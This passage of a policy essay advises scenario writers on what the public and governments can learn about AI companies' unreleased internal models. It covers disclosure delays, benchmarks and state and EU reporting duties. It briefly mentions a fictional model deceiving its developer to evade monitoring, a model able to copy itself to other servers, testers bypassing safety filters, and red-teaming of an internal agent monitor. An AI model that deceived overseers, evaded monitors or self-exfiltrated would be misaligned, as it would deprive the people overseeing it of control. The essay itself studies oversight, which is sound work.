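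The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing OpenAI's striking mathematical results about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options (e^0.99), compared with 2.1 for the 0.76 model.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year, from February 2026. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a score of around 0.7. The drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace, but less than five months at the new one. A forecaster who knew only the old trend could therefore be wrong by more than two years about when those abilities would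 appear.

The public learned of this acceleration about nine months after it began. The true delay is longer, because the chart dates most models by their release and OpenAI must have trained them earlier. The chart also includes an unreleased OpenAI model that scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders know that it exists and how well it predicts code, but not what it can do for a researcher.

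Pachocki himself notes that companies' scores are hard to compare because they use different data, and that the score misses improvements from later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4, although almost three years separate them. He adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. If later models used longer tokens, each token would be harder to predict, which would make progress before 2026 look too slow and exaggerate the acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

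Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calls OpenAI's publication of its internal pretraining metrics "great and rare transparency". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no comparable figures are available from other companies. A scenario author can therefore let the public follow one company's pretraining in late 2026, but the public should not be able to work out from those figures who is ahead.

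### How long the public waited

| Event | First public account | Delay | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff start using Mythos Preview, February 24 | Exposed draft, March 26 | 30 days | It exists; what Anthropic claims it can do |
| The same event | System card, April 7 | Six weeks | Detailed test results and some internal use |
| Model 2 finishes training, July | Risk report, August | Under two months | It exists; staff use it heavily |
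| Models 3 and 4 finish training, August to October | METR's assessment, November 5 | Up to about three months | They exist; Anthropic's progress has sped up |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face's disclosure, July 16; full reports, August 26 | Three days; about six weeks | What the agents did in one incident |
| OpenAI's agents improve at research tasks, March to October | OpenAI's update, November 18 | Under three weeks for the October figures | What staff use agents for, and how often they succeed |
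| Alpöge and Claude finish the Riemann proof, November 16 | Publication, November 20 | Four days | One ability |
| Staff debate keeping models internal | Axios, November 24 | Unknown | What staff fear |
| OpenAI's pretraining speeds up, from February | OpenAI's figures, November | About nine months | How fast one measure is improving |

The public usually learned that a model existed within three months. It took longer to learn of changes in the speed of progress, because outsiders needed data from several models and the companies had to decide to release that data. The true average delay is probably longer than the table suggests, since the table can't include models that are still secret.

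### What the companies chose to tell

In November 2026, news readers could learn the code names of three unreleased Anthropic models and roughly when their training ended. In the scenario AI 2027, the public has no comparable information about OpenBrain's unreleased models during 2027.

However, most of the information reached the public because a company allowed it to, though some of the documents also met legal reporting duties. The main exceptions are the exposed draft, Hugging Face's disclosure and what staff told Axios. Scripps News similarly says in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public has learned about AI and its risks mainly from the companies themselves.

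METR's assessment shows how much control a company can keep over what the public learns, even when it invites an outside assessor. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, especially if faster progress is itself dangerous. But redacting for this reason means that the public is least likely to see the evidence that best explains the speed-up.

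A company can also sound more certain in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR, which saw both, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this about three months after the original report.

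Outsiders can still check a company's reasoning, as METR (2026) did when it found Anthropic's February report inadequately supported, but they can't test a model they don't have access to. When Anthropic calls Model 2 a "noticeable improvement", readers can do little more than compare the phrase with earlier ones or trust METR.

A scenario should explain why a company discloses information as clearly as it explains why the company withholds it. In 2026, evidence of rapid progress supported Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for a slower pace. If a company in 2027 decides that such evidence would attract regulators or help a rival, it could stop publishing most of it.

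### Why public benchmarks run late

Most people outside the companies follow AI through tests of released models. The best known is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying METR's chart of these results and repeats a half-serious claim that the chart is keeping the world's stock markets from falling.

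If the time horizon doubles every four months and the best public model is four months behind the best internal one, the internal model can do tasks twice as long as the public model can. If the delay stays constant, a chart of public models is four months late but still shows the right rate of growth. If the delay grows from three months to six over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress in that year, so progress looks a quarter slower than it is.

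Forecasters who rely on released models will be late to notice when a company's research speeds up, because the first models to benefit are still internal. In the meantime, they go on extending the old, slower trend. In *AI 2027*, someone who tested only released models would see almost no progress at OpenBrain in the first half of 2027, and then a huge jump in July.

Something similar, though much milder, happened in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace hadn't changed. That argument fails once the internal models are included. The estimate itself rose only from about 1.7 times the old pace to 1.9, well within METR's margin of error. Forecasters had been further off. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up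 of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's own staff had not expected a substantial one. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's assessment, so people who read it had some warning.

Benchmarks can also fail on models that anyone can use. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had too few difficult ones left to find its limit. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still found public models increasingly hard to measure.

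But a public chart can be months behind the best model and still overstate how useful that model is to its developer. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work, because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade. OpenAI's own figures support him, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks are different. In October its agents completed only 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, while Opus 4.6 had managed 12-hour benchmark tasks half the time in February. So a scenario author can't safely assume that insiders always know something more alarming than the public does.

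### Filling in each month

An author can track this in a table that lists, for each month, what the public knows about the four things and how it found out. Here is part of one for *AI 2027*.

| Month in 2027 | Does the public know the model exists? | What it can do? | What it is used for? | How fast models are improving? | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, Agent-2 | Probably | Only that OpenBrain calls it dangerous | No | No | OpenBrain's explanation for not releasing it |
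| May, Agent-3 | Unclear | No | No | Most people underestimate it | News spreading slowly from officials |
| July, Agent-3 | Probably | Partly, from a weaker copy | Unclear | They see one sudden jump | Launch of Agent-3-mini |
| October, Agent-4 | Yes | Yes, from leaked tests | Partly | Unclear | Whistleblower and newspaper |

An author who borrows the plot has to decide what the public knows wherever an entry is marked "unclear". After the October leak, for example, the public knows that Agent-4 is dangerous but may not know that OpenBrain makes a year's progress every week. Knowing this might lead voters to want an immediate halt instead of settling for an inquiry.

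Each "yes" needs a date and a source, meaning the person or document that made the information public. If the author can't name a source, the answer should be "no". The 2026 delays are a reasonable starting point: one to three months for the public to learn that a model exists, and three to nine months to learn of a change in speed. The author should lengthen these delays if the company has stopped preparing launches, publishing reports or inviting outside reviewers, and shorten them if many staff are unhappy.

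The public's row also limits what characters outside the company can say. A journalist or forecaster in the story should reason from that row, not from what the author knows. If an outsider correctly guesses the internal model's strength in May, the author should be able to point to the evidence the outsider used.

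## Working out what governments can know

Officials can learn about a withheld model from private briefings, confidential reports and their own tests, none of which the public sees. *AI 2027* shows how easily one of these channels can fail. OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, before deployment. But the company takes this to mean only external deployment, and by May 2027 it has released neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3, so it has technically kept its promise while leaving the British government uninformed. The European Union's knowledge is also out of date, because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there.

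Washington is much better informed. Of the 50 officials who know Agent-2's full abilities in January, 15 work in the White House, 10 each in the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency, and 5 in the American AI safety institute. None of them works for Congress, a state or an allied government. OpenBrain gives its formal briefing in February, partly because officials might find out anyway and be displeased. After China steals the model that month, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team to prevent further thefts. These staff also give Washington a source inside the company that doesn't depend on OpenBrain's presentations.

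London gets limited access to Agent-3 in August, but it owes this to the White House and not to OpenBrain's promise.

OpenBrain briefs the White House because it wants goodwill, and an author who borrows this motive should check that it still holds as the scenario progresses. Officials are already discussing whether to nationalise the company in February, and a company that expected to be nationalised would have good reason to show them less.

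### Which duties begin before release

OpenBrain's narrow definition of deployment has counterparts in real law. California and New York both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared these laws with the EU's rules and a proposed federal law. They found that developers generally must make the most detailed disclosures when they release a model, and have lighter duties or none when they use it internally.

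In both states, the law applies to a company once it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. If the company's revenue was above $500 million in the previous year, it counts as a large developer and must publish a safety framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks in general. The framework has to cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights. Once staff are using a model, the developer must also give the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments. It has to publish a report on that particular model only when a third party gets access.

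Restricted access counts as deployment under these definitions, unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The first partners to receive Mythos Preview used it to secure their software, so their access would require a public report, while a government tester's access would not. A company in a scenario can therefore let the UK government test its model without having to publish anything about it.

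Both states require a large developer to explain how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper criticise both laws for not defining that word. A model can go from a few experiments to daily work with no obvious date when extensive use began. The vagueness affects reporting less, because the duty to send risk summaries applies to any internal use, however limited.

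The federal proposal in their comparison, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is far more than any state receives. But the department would first have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on deployment without compliance would not affect a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal model for years without the department finding out, unless an employee spoke up.

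### California's confidential summaries

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which California enacted in September 2025. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The law doesn't require the office to approve the schedule, so a company in a scenario could plausibly report twice a year.

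What a summary contains depends on what the company has assessed. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident has to involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Agent-2's ability to copy itself to other servers would probably belong in the summary. Its tripling of OpenBrain's research speed could be left out, because the law doesn't count faster research as a catastrophic risk. California could therefore learn that the company has a dangerous model without learning that its lead over its rivals is growing.

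The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them. It is unclear whether California could share a summary with the federal government. Kwon and Casper describe a general power to share reports with other authorities, but in AGORA's copy of the law, the relevant clause covers only incident reports and reports from employees. An employee's warning might therefore reach the federal government more easily than the company's summary.

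The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most incidents count only if they cause physical injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Agent-4's behavior might qualify, but the 15 days would not begin until OpenBrain discovered the deception.

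The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. This rule lets officials punish a lie they discover later, but it doesn't give them the test results they would need to discover it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The act resembles California's law, but the differences matter when deciding who in a scenario knows what.

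The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to send their internal-use summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The office may share these summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Officials in Washington could therefore learn about a withheld model from a financial regulator in New York, although the regulator doesn't have to tell them. The public can't obtain the summaries under this law either.

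Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The registration lists the company's offices, main owners and contacts but no models, so officials learn whom to contact but not which models to ask about. The office can write further reporting rules, so a scenario author can realistically have the law strengthened during 2027 without a new vote.

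The act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company that kept its best model entirely within California could argue that the act did not cover it. The fines are also small for OpenBrain, which earns $1 million about every 15 minutes in 2026. They are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a version from before final passage, requires the published framework to cover risks from internal use. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), large developers send summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the summaries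 are confidential and that a different schedule requires the agency's agreement. Incident reports are due to both the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit. The auditors check whether the developer followed its own framework and the law, and Wilson Sonsini notes that they must get unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The law also sets rules for publishing the audit report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could therefore reveal that a developer had ignored its own rules for internal models, even if the report didn't describe what those models can do.

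The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, if that is later. By then, in the branch of *AI 2027* where OpenBrain keeps racing, Agent-5 has already replaced Agent-4. In a scenario where an auditor finds Agent-4 in 2027, the company must have volunteered for an early audit.

### What Europe's rules cover

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. Companies can sign a code of practice that sets out how to meet them. Whether these duties apply to a purely internal model is less clear than in the American states, and Kwon and Casper stress that nobody has yet tested the key boundaries.

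The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU, including for its own use, but its duties for the underlying models begin when a company places a model on the market. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before the legal articles, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff who use a model for research usually give it tools and access to company computers, so they are using such a system. The Act exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that this would protect a company using a model to develop its next product.

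This reading would bring a model under the Act if staff used it in an office in Paris or Dublin. It is much less convincing for a model used only in San Francisco. Recitals also guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create duties themselves, so a company could dispute this reading even for a model used in Paris.

How much Brussels learns about an internal model depends on whether the model counts as placed on the market. For a model on the market, a company that has signed the code must give regulators a detailed report on its abilities, test results and safeguards. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework. But if the recital makes that model count as placed on the market, the company arguably owes the detailed report as well. An author can choose either reading, provided that the company's lawyers and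 the European officials in the story have a reason to disagree about it.

The Act also contains a duty that can begin during training. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which is normally 10^25 operations. Again, a company could argue that this doesn't apply to a model it never intends to offer or use in Europe.

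Signatories must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity. They must also update a model's report when its abilities change materially, for example because it has new tools. The company judges whether a change is material, so a long series of small improvements might never lead to an update.

| Law | What starts the duty for an unreleased model | What officials receive | When | Can the public see it? |
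|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Use in the EU, on one reading; perhaps training | A general framework; possibly a detailed report on the model | Framework kept up to date; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Mostly not |
| California SB 53 | Internal use by a large developer | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule; incidents within 15 days | Only the general framework |
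| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Internal use, if the model is partly in New York | The same kind of summaries; the company's registration | Every three months, or as agreed; incidents within 72 hours | Only the framework and a list of registered companies |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Internal use by a large developer | The same kind of summaries; audits from 2028 | Every three months, or as agreed; incidents within 72 hours | The framework and, later, the audit report |

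### What companies share voluntarily

The American and British testing institutes depend largely on companies' cooperation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI have given both institutes access to unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways around them, including some that worked on almost any request, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters.

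This arrangement suits a company that is preparing a launch. A company that plans to keep its model in-house has less need for help with customer filters, so it could stop inviting testers just when governments would learn most from their work. Testers can still get early access to a model that never goes on general release. Government organisations tested Mythos Preview before its April announcement, for example. But Anthropic was about to give that model to outside partners, so the case is weaker evidence about a model like Agent-2, which has no outside users.

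Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across several companies. A METR employee, David Rein, also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found new weaknesses. Such work shows that outsiders can examine models that haven't been released, even when no law requires it. However, METR isn't a government body, and officials learn only what it publishes or what the company allows it to share. METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed that a company can redact most of the best evidence.

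If Anthropic keeps its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, they should come across models that it never plans to sell. A scenario writer who includes these evaluators has to decide whom they may tell. They could be the first to alert a government if they are allowed to contact a regulator, but officials will learn nothing from them if they report only to the company's board.

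The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. It may encourage companies to be more open, but it can't compel them to tell officials about a model they want to keep secret. In a scenario, Washington should learn about a withheld model through the accord only if the company has a reason to honour it for that model.

### Proposals for fuller reports

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report regularly on the models they use for important internal work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's systems. The reports would also cover models that some outsiders can use, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by giving a few partners access. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a company that releases nothing might never publish another card.

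Their list of questions covers what the models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who oversees them. They would start with four that they consider most useful for the burden involved:

1. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
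4. What share of the changes to the company's training process does a human expert review, and how?

Officials would learn the internal-public gap directly from the answer to the second question. The answer to the fourth would help them judge how much of the research still depends on people. They would not get a progress multiplier from either answer, but with both they would know much more about OpenBrain than a California summary has to include.

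The most obvious objection to disclosure is that it could reveal trade secrets. If a company disclosed how it divides its computing power between internal and public models, rivals might learn about a new training run months before launch and put more of their own chips into research. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only broad summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. This answers most of the objection, but the public would still rely on officials to notice problems and act on them.

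Security is harder to settle because a published description of safeguards could help someone break them, or help a model escape its monitors. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate the methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe safely, from the specific filters and monitors that catch violations. Details of those filters and monitors belong in secure documents for a small audience. That audience still has to protect those documents, which is hard in a scenario where Chinese spies have been inside the leading company for years.

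Regulators also can't easily tell whether a report is accurate. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. This argument is persuasive for a company that expects to face the same regulators for decades, but less so for one that expects to build superintelligence within a year, because the penalty might come after the race to build it is over.

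A quarterly report can also be out of date soon after it arrives. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. No single change looks important enough to report, but by March the model may be very different. Agent-2, whose weights change every day, would be an extreme case.

The problem grows as research speeds up. If OpenBrain sends a perfectly accurate report at the end of March 2027 and the next one three months later, it makes about 10.5 months of normal progress in between, at the overall pace implied by its multipliers (2.5 + 2.5 + 5.5). By the same calculation, three months at the September multiplier of 50 would contain more than six years of normal progress, so a reporting schedule that seems frequent in 2026 would by then give officials mostly outdated information.

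Charnock and colleagues would require a report every 90 days or after any significant change in how a company uses its internal models, whichever comes first. The company would still have to decide what is significant. One possible rule they mention is that it would report whenever something undermined its previous argument that the model was safe. Kwon and Casper discuss a more mechanical alternative, a limit on how much computing power a company may use to run a model before it has to report. Officials could check such a limit more easily, but a company might exceed it with a harmless model or stay below it with a dangerous one.

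### One model and four capitals

Suppose a large California developer starts using a new model for AI research in January 2027 and never gives anyone outside the company access to it. It is the company's best model and exceeds every legal threshold. The company has signed the European code, has no reportable incidents and follows the usual three-month schedule. Congress passes no new law, and nobody leaks anything.

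| Capital | What it learns for certain | When | What it might also learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Nothing | Never | A full briefing if the company wants goodwill; a summary if New York passes one on |
| Sacramento | The company's summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | By early April, then every three months | More from an employee who reports a danger |
| Brussels | Only the company's general framework | On the framework's own schedule | A notice during training, or a detailed report if the Act covers the model |
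| London | Nothing | Never | Test results if the company invites its institute; information from Washington |

California's government is the only one with a clear legal right to regular information about the risks of using this model. But the summary it receives may not name the model or describe its effect on research, and only a few state officials will read it. If the company has briefed the White House, the governor could easily know less than the President's staff.

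*AI 2027* came out before California passed its law, so the 50 informed officials it lists are all federal. An author adapting the story now should add a few people in California's emergency office. They would receive their first summary covering Agent-2 by early April, about two months after the White House briefing and after OpenBrain had built Agent-3. To keep the state out of the plot, the author could instead have the federal government override California's law early in 2027, which is one of the favours OpenBrain hopes for from the White House.

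Brussels is the hardest capital to portray in a scenario. If the company has researchers in the EU who use the model, European officials have a reasonable claim to a detailed report from January onwards. But they may not know to ask for it, because a general framework doesn't have to list unreleased models. A hearing about the company's European office is therefore more believable if someone has already told them about the model.

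The company could also change every row of the table by giving the model to a few dozen outside firms for their own use in April. California and New York would then both require a public report by the time those firms got access, and officials in London and Brussels could read it the same day as everyone else.
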